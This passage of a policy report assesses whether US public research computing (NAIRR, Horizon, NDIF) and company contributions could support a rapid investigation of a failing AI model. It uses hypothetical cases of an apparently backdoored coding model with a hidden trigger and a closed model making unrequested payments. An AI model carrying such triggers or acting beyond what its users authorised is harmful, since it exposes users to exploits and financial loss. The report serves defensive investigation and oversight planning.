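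The hardware needed for a repair depends on the type of repair. Investigators can test a filter or a new instruction with the same setup they used to reproduce the failure. Further training needs more memory, because the usual method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter to store the weight itself, the correction to apply to it, and a running record of past corrections. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, or 200 chips of 80 gigabytes. Only DeltaAI and Vista have that many H100-class chips. Once the model fits, the training can be short. It takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so a correction based on 10 million pieces needs 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, roughly 40 percent of an H100's maximum, 200 chips finish in under 13 minutes. Other methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones,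 so they need little more memory than running the model does.

Showing that the repair works at scale takes much longer. On the assumptions above, the 3 million runs needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would occupy all 1,360 H100-class chips for just over three days. The largest job allowed on Horizon uses 256 nodes, enough for 85 copies of the model, which would finish the runs in 37 hours. This would meet the deadline only if the repair is ready by Tuesday evening and the center devotes a quarter of its newest machine to the test.

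### Repeating the training

Investigators may suspect that the training data caused the fault, for example because an attacker planted bad examples in it. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspicious data. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. A run of that size would take about two years on 4,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and almost six years on the 1,360 chips on NAIRR's list.

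Horizon's chips are faster than assumed above. The Texas center gives the machine's peak speed as 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for the number format that most training uses. At that speed, the run would take 58 days. No training run sustains peak speed, so it would take considerably longer, and the limit of 1,024 chips per job would lengthen it further. Even at peak speed, 72 hours would cover only 5 percent of the run.

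Instead of repeating the full training run, a team could train two small models, one with the suspicious data and one without, and see whether the fault appears only in the first. Training each model, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text), would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 50 minutes on 100 H100-class chips. A positive result would be a strong lead, but a negative one would be weaker evidence because a large model may pick up a pattern that a small one misses.

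| Task for a trillion-parameter model | H100-class chips on NAIRR's list | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Test one trigger 3,000 times | 32 chips, 3 hours | 12 chips, 3 hours |
| Adjust all the weights with 10 million pieces of text | 200 chips, under an hour | 84 chips, under an hour |
| Run 3 million tests of a repair | All 1,360 chips, just over 3 days | 1,020 chips, 37 hours |
| Repeat a training run of 10²⁶ operations | All 1,360 chips, almost 6 years | All 4,000 chips, from 2 months at peak speed to 2 years |

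The machines therefore have enough computing power to reproduce a failure, examine the model's internals and try out most repairs, provided investigators have the weights. A very strict test of a repair would need most of the capacity of a large machine. The machines could not retrain the model within a three-day deadline, and almost no other organisation could.

### Running a misbehaving model on a shared computer

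A faulty model may also do harm while investigators are testing it. In case A, a thorough team would run some of the programs the coding model writes to check whether an intruder could exploit them. In case B, the model may never repeat the failure unless the test appears to let it move money. Investigators would have to give it imitation accounts and cut it off from the internet and from other users' files.

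The Texas center already makes Horizon's users responsible for any process that an AI system launches on their behalf, and it deducts the computing from their allocation. That is reasonable for a researcher with a coding assistant. But in an emergency, the investigators would know beforehand that the model was unsafe, so the center itself would probably want to approve how the model was isolated before the first test.

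The team would also have to protect its evidence, because Horizon's main working storage has no backup and the center may delete files that nobody has opened for ten days. If the investigation led to a lawsuit, the team would need its records for years, so it would have to copy them elsewhere before giving the machine back.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) sets up very large models for research groups, most of which would rather avoid that work. Northeastern University built the service with a $9 million NSF award, and the original plan was to use DeltaAI, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF's *The Fabric* now lists Delta, an older NCSA machine, and its H200 and A40 chips.

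With an ordinary commercial service, a user sends text to a model and gets text back. NDIF also lets the user read and change the model's calculations in between. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes how an experiment runs.

Suppose a researcher in case A wants to find where the coding model reacts to the suspicious comment. On her laptop, she writes a short program with NNsight, NDIF's free software library. The program specifies a point in the model, such as the output of layer 60, and what to do there. She might record the activity at that point, or replace it with the activity the model produces when it processes code without the comment. NNsight turns the experiment into a graph, which is a list of operations and how they depend on one another, and sends it to NDIF instead of running it on the laptop.

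NDIF already has the model in memory, divided among several GPUs. As the model processes the input, the service runs the researcher's operations at the points she specified. It then gathers the results from the GPUs and returns only the values she marked for saving. If the hidden flaw disappears when she replaces the activity at layer 60, the signal that causes it probably passes through that layer. She can narrow down the cause by repeating the test at other layers, and then on smaller parts of one layer.

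NDIF would save time in an emergency in two ways. On an ordinary supercomputer, setup time grows almost in proportion to the model's size, because the machine must first load all the weights. With NDIF, the researcher skips that step, and a task may take a fraction of a second. She also avoids moving large amounts of data. Sending the 8 gigabytes from one fully recorded conversation to a laptop at 100 megabits a second would take 11 minutes, while the result of a comparison made on NDIF's own chips might be a few numbers.

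NDIF also makes efficient use of scarce chips, because many people can share one loaded copy of a model. Stanzione describes a laboratory whose AI model needed 1.5 terabytes of linked memory and had to stay loaded for about 18 months, which would have tied up about $1 million of hardware. A standby reserve that kept its own copy of every important open-weight model loaded would tie up hardware in this way for each one. A service that researchers use every day could keep the most popular models ready at no extra cost.

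NDIF has limits that would matter in case A. The largest model listed on NDIF's page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. The page also lists gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, along with a small older language model and an image generator. Users can ask NDIF to load other open models, including checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. An investigating team could use checkpoints to find out when the fault first appeared, but few developers publish them.

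Model size is a harder limit. NSF wants scientists to be able to examine models with a trillion parameters (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory, which fits on six H200s, but a trillion-parameter model would need 15 H200s. NDIF might have to borrow chips from the rest of Delta, and its users would then have to wait for a center to free those chips, like anyone else.

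Interpretability research also lags behind the models that companies and the public use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most of it studies models far less capable than the best open-weight ones, and that the gap to the best closed models is even wider. In case A, nobody would know until Monday afternoon whether a method that works on a small model would also work on the failing one.

A team that only needs to reproduce a failure has simpler options. Purdue and Indiana University run language models on Anvil and Jetstream2 as a service for researchers, according to NJEdge (2026). If either service already had the failing model loaded, users with accounts could send it test inputs immediately.

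### Why access can matter more than chips

One copy of a trillion-parameter model occupies 32 of the 1,360 H100-class chips on NAIRR's list, or a little over 2 percent. More chips let a team run more tests in the same time, but access to the model's weights lets it run different and better tests, sometimes far better.

Suppose that a model misbehaves only when five particular words appear in a certain order, and that each could be any of 10,000 common words. There are 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try on any computer. A team with the model's weights can calculate how small changes to the input would raise or lower the chance of the bad output, and use this to search towards the trigger, though the search may still get stuck. A team that can only send text and read the answers has much less information to guide its search, however many chips it has.

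David Bau, who leads NDIF, argued in a July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, that companies protect their property by closing their models, but independent researchers then can't examine the internals, so fewer people with different views get to study them. NDIF is well suited to studying open-weight models, but by itself it can't help with a closed one, because it can load only weights that somebody has given it.

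Its software, NNsight, might still help. It is free, and anyone can use it on their own hardware. In case B, the developer could in principle install something similar on its own computers and let approved outsiders send experiments to the failing model. The weights would stay inside the company, and the outsiders would not need a supercomputer because the experiments would run on the developer's chips.

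Under this arrangement, the company could read every experiment and learn what the investigators suspected. Its lawyers might object that the returned values reveal how the model works. The investigators would also have to trust that they were examining the version that failed rather than one the company had quietly repaired. They could partly check this by replaying inputs from customers' own records and comparing the answers. Even with these weaknesses, the arrangement would help outsiders analyse the model far more than another 1,000 GPUs would.

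The number of chips becomes decisive again at the end of an investigation, when a repair has to be tested. Running 3 million tests takes a great deal of computing no matter who holds the weights, and if the model is open-weight, several centers can easily share the work. In case A, NAIRR's machines would be more valuable for this testing than for anything else.

### What NAIRR Secure protects

Most of NAIRR's resources are for open research. NAIRR Secure is for data that researchers may use but must keep private, such as patients' records. NSF included it in the work of the pilot's first year and listed demand for secure AI resources as one of that year's lessons (Antypas). Dahan and colleagues' list of the January 2026 resources includes one such facility, a secure enclave for statistical analysis of federal data. An enclave is a closed computing environment where approved people can analyse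 data but can't freely remove it. The list doesn't include a chip count for the enclave, and statistical work on records rarely needs hundreds of GPUs.

Ordinary NAIRR applicants must declare whether a project involves export-controlled code, proprietary data or personal health information. The declaration helps the matching committee avoid assigning an unsuitable machine, but it doesn't by itself protect the code or data.

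A privacy enclave may not be secure enough to hold a company's weights, because it mainly guards against researchers learning or publishing something about an individual. Foreign intelligence services could try to steal the weights of a leading model, and a single successful theft could not be undone. The enclave would also need at least 25 large GPUs inside it, and staff and suppliers whom the company was willing to trust. Nothing in the public description of NAIRR's secure resources suggests that they meet these conditions, so a developer would have good reason to refuse to put its weights there.

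Because the weights are so large, a strict limit on outgoing data would protect them quite well while still letting investigators take out their notes and charts. Stealing 2 terabytes would take 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but over five years if the enclave let out no more than 1 gigabyte a day.

It would not protect dangerous test results. The comment that triggers hidden flaws in case A might be one line long, short enough for a person to remember. To protect a finding like that, investigators need rules about who may know it and when they may tell others, and computing centers can't supply those rules with hardware. If the tests produced instructions for a chemical or biological weapon, they would belong in an Energy Department laboratory that does classified work.

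### The example of the COVID-19 consortium

The consortium of 2020 was a shared reserve without such rules. Skipping formal agreements saved time, but the National Science and Technology Council explained that their absence, along with the mix of public and private machines, limited the consortium to publishable research. The Council believed that a simple framework for proprietary work would have made the consortium more effective, particularly for companies developing treatments and for patient care.

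Case A is largely a cybersecurity problem, and the Council found that limit inadequate for cybersecurity and other sensitive uses. NAIRR's own rule on open results would cause the same difficulty.

NAIRR would not necessarily have to become a secret facility. In its response to the Council, Hewlett Packard Enterprise proposed that users of the reserve share their results, data and software, possibly after an embargo. For case A, a delay of a few weeks might be enough. Investigators would first tell the affected users and software makers, then publish the trigger once most of them had repaired their programs, which would still satisfy the rule on openness.

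### The same machines in cases A and B

In case A, the weights are public, so no one has to guard them. Investigators could run a copy of the model on Bridges-2 or Vista, use NDIF to examine its internals if NDIF could load it, and spread the final tests over several centers. They would have to keep the trigger and the list of vulnerable organisations confidential. On an ordinary research computer, other users can't normally read a team's private files, but the center's administrators can. That risk is probably acceptable for an embargo of a few weeks.

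The three kinds of sensitive material in case B should be held in different places. The weights should stay with the developer, where approved outsiders could study them. The details of the fault could go to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, or another agency that already handles such information. The logs contain customers' messages, account records and payments, and independent investigators need them to check the company's account of what went wrong. They take up little space and need few GPUs. Because they are personal and commercial data, they are the material in case B closest to what NAIRR Secure's planners intended it to hold. An enclave with strict access rules could plausibly hold them if the developer or a court agreed to hand them over.

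## Whether company contributions would hold in a crisis

Besides the large public machines, NAIRR includes cloud computing, commercial AI models, software, datasets and staff time from companies and nonprofits. They gave these for research, often for a fixed period, and none has publicly promised anything for an AI emergency.

### What the contributors give

NSF lists 28 nongovernmental contributors and what each offered. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Voltage Park and Cerebras offered computing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq and SambaNova offered access to AI models that run on company computers. Databricks and Weights & Biases gave access to software for handling data and tracking training. The Allen Institute for AI contributed Dolma, a large open collection of text for training language models, and the Regenstrief Institute contributed clinical data. AMD and Intel mainly offered staff help to researchers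 who use their chips.

Seven contributors put a dollar value on their pledges, totaling about $57 million. Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million of it, or 87 percent, so losing either would matter far more than losing any of the other five. Fierce Sensors' launch-day article *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* put expected federal support at tens of millions of dollars, with a similar amount from the private sector.

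Some of the smaller gifts could be more useful in case A, the faulty open-weight coding model, than their value suggests, and using them doesn't take many GPUs. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for download, so it could put a warning on the model's page within minutes. MLCommons offered its platform for testing AI systems, and IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety.

### What became of the largest pledges

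In January 2024, Nvidia promised $30 million over two years, including $24 million for DGX Cloud, its service for renting clusters of Nvidia servers, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. FedTech (2024) reported that the first offering was about 1,000 node-months. At the usual eight GPUs per DGX node, that was about 5.8 million GPU-hours.

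Nvidia wrote in June 2026 that each project got at least four nodes for at least a month. Four nodes with 80-gigabyte chips can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so Nvidia's smallest grant would have suited an emergency investigation well. But Michael and Middelkoop's slides from September 2025 list DGX Cloud as "On Pause", along with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and slides by Dahan and colleagues show all three still paused in January 2026. Neither set of slides gives a reason. Nvidia's two-year contribution was nearly over by January 2026, and researchers may have used it up.

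Public employees also had to make Nvidia's gift usable. In December 2024, 11 months after the pledge, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (Bruch, 2024) reported that NSF would pay the center's staff to help research groups set up their work on DGX Cloud. Mahidhar Tatineni led that project and is now one of the leaders of NAIRR's operations center (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). The operations center therefore has at least one person who knows how to prepare a donated cluster for a new team.

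In *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), Microsoft announced $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Researchers with large projects can ask for A100 GPUs joined by fast connections. For smaller projects, Microsoft recommends training on a single machine with at most 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, less than a third of what DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs.

In August 2025, Microsoft also offered to support up to three projects with as much as $3.5 million in credits each, according to *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), a notice from the University of Central Florida. It's unclear whether the money was new or part of the original $20 million. That call has closed, and Microsoft has told researchers only to "stay tuned" for more.

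| Contributor | Pledge | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million over two years, including $24 million of DGX Cloud | DGX Cloud paused by September 2025 |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits, with access to AI models | On offer in January 2026; the later call for three large projects has closed |
| Voltage Park | 1 million hours on H100 GPUs | On offer in January 2026 |
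| Cerebras | Up to 4 exaflops (4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second) of AI computing | On offer in January 2026 |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | Paused by September 2025 |
| Google | Notebook software, data services, and work on competitions and model testing | Google Cloud paused by September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model access | On offer in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 climate researchers | On offer in January 2026 |
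| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Supercomputer time, discounts and software | NSF lists it as "proposed" |

The number of partners is a poor guide to how much help is available. NAIRR began with 25 and reached 28 when Groq, Lexset and Voltage Park joined. In September 2026, NSF referred to "over 25 private-sector partners" without explaining the change, but this is consistent with 28 and is not evidence that any had left. NSF's list of 28 names the organisations that made commitments during the pilot, so it would still include a company that had given everything it promised. In January 2026, researchers could apply for 14 private offerings, and another three were paused.

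Contributors also made their pledges to a temporary programme. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF has extended it, but the extension does not oblige companies to extend their contributions.

### Who decides how a gift is used

Companies have seats on NAIRR's matching committee, but the published procedure neither gives them a veto nor requires them to accept a project. A company that wanted to avoid an awkward investigation could probably tell the committee it had no capacity left, and nobody outside the company could easily check.

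Companies can also direct their contributions more openly. According to the NAIRR Pilot, resources may have their own eligibility rules, and providers differ in the privacy and security they offer. Microsoft prefers projects that can start immediately and keep its larger GPU systems fully used. An emergency team would be ready to start but might leave the GPUs idle for hours while it studied the results.

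In the deep partnerships, each company's offer has its own deadline and review. Microsoft welcomed all proposals in 2025 but was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. FedScoop reported at the launch that some of the original gifts were for specific uses. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of its credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social impacts, which would fit an emergency investigation. Anthropic's pledge was for climate research, so investigators would need Anthropic to agree to a new purpose.

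A gift may have its own end date, in addition to NAIRR's 12-month limit on projects. Microsoft wanted its three large projects to spend their credits by June 15, 2026. If case A had begun on June 16, a team with millions of dollars in credits the day before might have had none.

Even valid credits are usable only if the provider has enough free chips. Voltage Park's million hours would run 1,000 GPUs for almost 42 days, but only if the company had that many free at the time. Some services also cap what a team can use. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, works with NAIRR and offers time on the Mass Open Cloud, which has about 270 Nvidia GPUs. NAIRR projects get credits there with a maximum quota, according to the AI Alliance's *Details on the Mass Open Cloud Usage*. A team that reached its quota overnight would need to find someone with the authority to raise it.

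### Whether the rules allow dangerous tests

AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models for fraud or malicious software, and they may suspend accounts that seem to break these rules. An emergency investigation could look like abuse. In case B, where a closed model makes payments that nobody requested, investigators would try thousands of times to get the model to make such a payment from an imitation account. An automated system might block them after a few dozen attempts.

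Some contributors evidently expected researchers to test their models. OpenAI's credits cover safety evaluations, and Google offered to work with NAIRR on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But neither company specified in its pledge which tests it would allow. Meta offered to support research on its Llama models only as far as their licences permit.

Investigators have more freedom in case A because they can download the weights and run the model on a university computer. The developer can't suspend them halfway through a test, although its licence still applies. If they rent the computer from a cloud company, they also have to follow that company's rules, which might forbid checking whether an intruder could exploit the model's programs.

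NSF could solve much of this problem by getting written permission from the companies before an emergency. The permission would need to name the approved investigators, describe the tests they may run, and give the phone number of someone who can restore a blocked account at any hour. Granting it would be a very small burden for the companies, though their lawyers might want to limit it to isolated systems and imitation data.

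### When a contributor is under investigation

The company in case B contributes to NAIRR, so its gifts could give it influence over an investigation of its own product. Its representative on the matching committee could learn who was investigating and what they planned to test. If the investigators used the company's cloud, its administrators could see when they were working and how much computing they used. If the investigators used model access donated by the company, it could tell their requests apart from those of ordinary customers and even give them a repaired version of the model. Employees who helped the investigators would be working for the company whose conduct was in question.

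A company acting in good faith may still hinder outside investigators. An engineer who wants to fix the fault quickly may replace the model before outsiders have recorded how it behaved. A lawyer may delay the release of logs because they contain customers' data.

Investigators could use NAIRR's option to hide a project from its non-government partners. This would keep out the company under investigation, but they would also lose help from all the other partners in that group. A better rule would exclude only that company. Its representative would leave the committee for that case, but its engineers could still answer the investigators' factual questions.

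Investigators can do without donated model access because ordinary access is cheap. Michael and Middelkoop's slides include a sample budget based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, 3,000 short test conversations of 2,000 tokens in and 2,000 out would cost $120 in total. Tests that used 50 times as much text would cost $6,000. An agency could pay through ordinary customer accounts, which would make it harder for the company to treat investigators differently from other customers. Paid access works only while the company keeps the faulty model available, and it doesn't include the logs or weights.

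Companies that didn't build the failing model may still have a stake in what investigators find. Microsoft's contribution includes OpenAI models through Azure, so a cloud provider can earn money from a model that another company developed. A competitor, by contrast, might win customers if the investigators reached a damning conclusion. Investigators could reduce both risks by running the main tests on public machines. If they also needed company computers, they could repeat a sample of the tests with two providers whose interests differ. Similar failure rates on both would make it less likely that either provider had influenced the result.

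The conflict is much less serious in case A because many organisations hold copies of the model. A provider can't easily tamper with the result when anyone can repeat the test elsewhere.

### The companies' own reasons to help

Supporters of a standby reserve can reply that companies don't need to be forced. In 2020, companies gave computing to the COVID-19 consortium without payment or formal contracts. Companies also have commercial reasons to support NAIRR. Nvidia expected to improve its technology by learning from the researchers who used it. In NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024), an Intel executive called the pilot important for "driving usage" of AI hardware and software, and NSF suggested that working with industry could create new markets.

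These motives explain why a company would train researchers on its products, but they are weaker reasons to interrupt service to paying customers for a three-day investigation. An emergency would give companies other reasons to help. In case A, a cloud company might have hundreds of customers running the flawed model and would want them to know how to repair their programs. In case B, competitors would want to know whether their own models had the same fault. The developer would want to resume selling its product, and an independent finding that the repair worked could help it win back customers.

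Self-interest is therefore a fairly good reason to expect the developer to help find and fix a fault, but not to expect it to help establish that it ignored a warning or released the update too early, since those findings could be used against it in court.

Willing companies may also have little to spare. If thousands of businesses in case B stopped using the model on Monday morning, many would switch to another company's model, and that company would need its chips for the new customers. In its comments on the proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise similarly warned that a crisis might disrupt the resources the reserve relied on. In case A, a cloud company might have used the coding model to write its own software. Its engineers would then be searching their own systems for flaws when the government asked for help.

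### What airlines get for accepting call-up

A binding promise would specify in advance how many chips the company would provide, how much notice it would get, when its commitment would end, and how payment and legal liability would be handled. The National Science and Technology Council concluded from the 2020 consortium that agreements negotiated beforehand were critical to getting results sooner. Its blueprint for the reserve suggested paying commercial cloud providers for the computing they supplied and giving them incentives to take part between emergencies.

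The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, one of the blueprint's models, shows how such an incentive can work. Airlines that join the fleet promise aircraft and crews to the Defense Department for use in a crisis. In return, they become eligible for the department's routine work moving troops and cargo, and larger commitments can earn them a larger share of it. The airlines use their aircraft commercially until the department calls them up, and it then pays for the flights. The department called up aircraft in August 2021 to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan.

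An airline gets its reward in quiet years, when it might otherwise be tempted to leave, and risks losing regular income if it breaks its promise. A company that donates cloud credits to NAIRR has no such income to lose. NSF has little to offer in exchange for the gift, so the company might stop giving if NSF also demanded a binding promise.

Other agencies have more to offer because they buy cloud computing for their own work. They could favour suppliers that promised emergency capacity, much as the Defense Department does with airlines. The promise need not be expensive. At $3 per GPU-hour, providing 1,000 GPUs for 72 hours, four times a year, would cost $864,000, less than 4 percent of the value of the DGX Cloud time Nvidia pledged. Suppliers would find it harder to free the chips within hours when other customers were using them.

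The comparison with airlines works well for computing but badly for closed models. One company's H100s can usually replace another's, just as the Defense Department can call another airline if one refuses to fly. But in case B, only one company has the failing model. Officials would need a separate agreement with each major developer, covering access to weights, logs and earlier versions. If a developer hadn't signed, buying more computing elsewhere wouldn't provide that access.

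### Hewlett Packard Enterprise's advice against opting out

The strictest published proposal came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers and now contributes to NAIRR. It advised that providers should not be able to opt out if their resources matched a need while the reserve was operating. No other response made the same recommendation in the National Science and Technology Council's summary of those it received.

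The company's other advice makes the rule less harsh. Providers would first decide what kind of help to offer, and how much, based on their own missions. A committee representing everyone involved would then help determine the contributions. A provider could therefore promise a modest amount, but it couldn't withdraw that promise in an emergency. Hewlett Packard Enterprise also wanted providers to receive incentives and the reserve to concentrate on computing that responders couldn't get elsewhere.

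The Council did not include the ban in its own design. It wanted firmer commitments from federally funded providers than in 2020, but it also described incentives for them to "opt in" and volunteer. The blueprint was advisory and could not bind any company.

A ban on opting out would make the reserve more dependable but probably smaller. Nvidia or Microsoft could assign lawyers to negotiate the terms and absorb the cost of an interruption, but a nonprofit that lends a few experts might leave rather than accept a duty it couldn't always meet. NSF could apply the ban only to providers of large-scale computing and let other contributors opt out.

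The rule would also need an exception for case B. If the company under investigation had promised computing to the reserve, a simple ban on opting out would require it to supply machines for the inquiry into its own model. The agreement should let the government decline a provider's help even though the provider can't withdraw it. The company should still have to preserve logs and earlier versions of the model after the government declines its computers.

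NAIRR's contributors could discuss such terms in their existing partner forum. According to NSF's call for bids to run the operations center, the contributors run the forum to share good practice and give feedback on their resources, NSF attends, and the center must join. The forum can't bind its members, but NSF could use it to find out which companies would sign an agreement and what they would want in return.

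## Whether the right experts could be called on

Officials could reach two groups of experts through NAIRR. The first is the staff at computing centers who help people run work on the centers' machines. The second is researchers with allocations, some of whom study how AI models fail, but these researchers owe NAIRR only progress reports on their own projects. Neither group has agreed to answer a call from the government at night.

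### What the computing centers' staff do

Researchers who get time on a supercomputer still have to move their data there, install software, choose settings and find out why jobs crash. The centers employ specialists to help. In June 2025, NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) extra money to support the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 computer more closely than usual. PSC assigns each project an "AI/Big Data Collaborator", and a wider team helps with managing the project and its allocation, using and administering the system, transferring and curating data, and security. PSC also offers video courses, webinars and a hackathon. It has not said how many people do this work, and one collaborator could look after several projects, so the scheme may involve far fewer than 30 specialists.

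If one of those 30 teams happened to study coding assistants, it would have a big advantage in case A, the faulty open-weight coding model, because its collaborator would already know the team's software and whom to ask at the center for more GPUs.

Center staff would speed up some of the four emergency jobs much more than others.

| Job | What center staff could speed up | What investigators would still need |
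|---|---|---|
| Find out what the model did | Copying and protecting the logs | People who can interpret them |
| Reproduce the failure | Installing the model and running thousands of tests | Ideas about what triggers the failure |
| Examine the internals | Storing and moving large recordings | Experience with interpretability methods |
| Test a remedy | Spreading the tests over many chips | Judgement about which inputs to try |

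Specialists would help most with reproducing the failure and testing a remedy, because both require running a large model many times. The earlier timeline for case A allowed four hours to install and check the model. If a specialist did this in one hour, investigators with 50 GPUs would gain 150 GPU-hours, less than half of what the timeline allowed for testing one trigger.

Staff could save much more time by preventing a bad setup. If poor settings made Horizon's chips ten times slower, 3,000 short tests of a trillion-parameter model would take over 31 of the 72 hours available, instead of about three.

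The operations center could refer investigators to the right specialist, since user support is one of its duties. One of its leaders, Mahidhar Tatineni, also directs user services at the San Diego center, according to Bruch.

### How many teams study AI failures

Officials could look for suitable teams in the abstracts on NAIRR's public list of projects. A careful count would include only projects that mainly aim to find, explain or prevent bad behaviour in an AI system. It would leave out, for example, a cancer project whose researchers only wanted reliable predictions.

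NSF's total of over 800 projects doesn't count these teams separately, but the programme's focus areas allow a rough estimate. The call that opened in May 2024, which ALCF reproduces, lists 13 areas. Eight cover methods or training that apply across fields, and the other five cover particular subjects, including AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. If 800 projects were divided equally among all 13 areas, about 62 would be in the AI safety area. If they were divided equally among the five subjects alone, 160 would be in it.

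Many of those projects will have ended, because allocations last up to 12 months. Roughly 900 teams and educators joined in the pilot's first two and a half years, about 500 of them in the final year of that period. If the same proportion holds for safety projects, between 35 and 90 relevant teams have a current allocation.

The equal shares are an assumption, and a count of the abstracts could give a quite different number. The pilot's first call, in January 2024, focused mainly on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The 35 first-round projects, announced in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, therefore probably included more than an equal share of safety work. Two of the five projects in NSF's second-anniversary article concern AI security or interpretability, but NSF chose the five as highlights, so they are weak evidence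 about the other projects.

The number of teams that could help is probably smaller. A specialist in protecting patients' privacy would count towards the total but might never have examined a language model's internals. A team might also consist of one professor and one student. But the list misses experts who use their own university's computers or work for companies.

### Whether officials have a list to call from

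No public document describes a NAIRR register of emergency skills, a list of experts to contact in a crisis, or an agreement that would let NAIRR call on them. The pilot office for the National Strategic Computing Reserve aims to coordinate access to technical expertise as well as computing, but NITRD's description of the office doesn't mention a roster of experts.

Cohen and Patel report that participants in the reserve's 2024 exercise suggested a list of contacts for advanced computing staff at the relevant agencies, and that many said finding those people was something they could do soon. Because the suggestion concerned computing staff, such a list would help officials find a machine but not necessarily someone who can trace a fault inside a language model. Only two of the 14 organisations at the exercise were universities.

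The NAIRR Pilot's first call added every lead researcher to a mailing list. An official could use it to ask for help within minutes, but by emailing the list about case A, the official would reveal to hundreds of people that a widely used coding model had an exploitable flaw before anyone had a fix. The official would also have to sort the replies by skill, which would delay the investigation.

Medical researchers built a better model during the pandemic. Clinical trials need independent boards to check that patients are safe, and the rush of COVID-19 trials needed many of them at once. *Clinical trials in a COVID-19 pandemic* describes a registry of experts willing to serve, which trial organisers could search for skills such as virology, biostatistics or ethics. NSF could set up something similar for AI at little cost, though willingness to join a board is a weaker commitment than agreeing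 to start work the same afternoon.

### How the 2020 consortium found its experts

The COVID-19 consortium advertised its computing and took proposals from scientists who thought they could use it, rather than calling anyone up. Committees of volunteers from many institutions met every day at 11 a.m. to review the proposals, and a matching committee assigned computers that afternoon. Researchers could start as early as the next morning, according to PSC.

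Companies also volunteered experts. On the consortium's website, maintained by a committee that included Brase and colleagues, Intel offered engineers to improve researchers' code and Nvidia offered a task force of researchers and data scientists. Microsoft made its research scientists available for advice. Government centers volunteered experts too. NERSC, an Energy Department supercomputing center in California, offered researchers personal help from its staff.

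Brase and colleagues explain that organisations wanting to join later had to describe the experts who would help researchers use what they offered. NAIRR could ask its providers for the same information in advance and use it to start a register of experts.

Even at the consortium's fastest pace, an open call for proposals would take up most of a three-day emergency. If officials in case A published a call at noon on Monday and a team wrote its proposal overnight, the reviewers would consider it at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. The team could start on Wednesday morning, with about 24 hours left.

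Open proposals also let researchers choose their own topics, which suited a pandemic because it raised many separate questions. In case A, several teams might offer to trace the fault inside the model while nobody offered to spend two days rewording triggers to see if a filter stopped them. The field is also small, so officials would want some of the best-qualified reviewers as investigators.

Participants in the 2024 exercise doubted that a permanent reserve would have the consortium's goodwill. They pointed out that the consortium had relied on volunteers in an extraordinary situation, and that people might take part differently in later crises. Open proposals would work better in the weeks after an emergency, when researchers could study the fault at length and look for it in other models.

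### What a working roster would need

The National Science and Technology Council wanted its reserve to have volunteer experts who, like the Merchant Marine's crews, were "organized, trained, and ready". For AI emergencies, that would require a list of named people and agreements with them and their employers.

Each entry should describe what the person has done, such as finding a hidden trigger in a language model or running a model across several nodes, because "AI expert" is too vague to be useful in an emergency. It should also give a phone number that works at night, any financial ties to AI developers, and the machines on which the person has an account. Citizenship matters for some machines, and the first NAIRR call included a question about it because some resources are at federal facilities with restrictions. NAIRR accounts would need to outlast the usual 12-month project so that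 members still have access when an emergency happens.

The roster would have to be much larger than the team. Suppose an investigation needs six people at a time, one for each of the four jobs plus a computing specialist and a coordinator. Working around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 18 people. If each person on the roster has an even chance of being free, a roster of 36 would provide 18 people on average, but often fewer. Officials would need about 47 names for a 95 percent chance of getting at least 18 people, and more in late December, when many people are away at once.

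The estimated 35 to 90 safety teams might provide that many if most of them had a suitable member. But NSF would also have to recruit outside NAIRR. In case B, a closed model makes payments nobody requested, and reading the logs calls for people who investigate computer intrusions and trace money through business accounts. Few of them are likely to have applied for research computing.

University employees generally can't promise their working time without their employer's consent. A professor's department would have to agree beforehand to have a colleague cover her classes for three days. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers often do much of the hands-on work, so their supervisors would have to release them too. Funders who pay them for other projects might also have to agree.

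NAIRR doesn't pay research staff, so an agency that called on experts would have to reimburse their universities or hire them as temporary consultants. The agency would need to settle the contract and the rate before an emergency. The developer of the failing model should not pay the experts directly, since they may have to contradict it.

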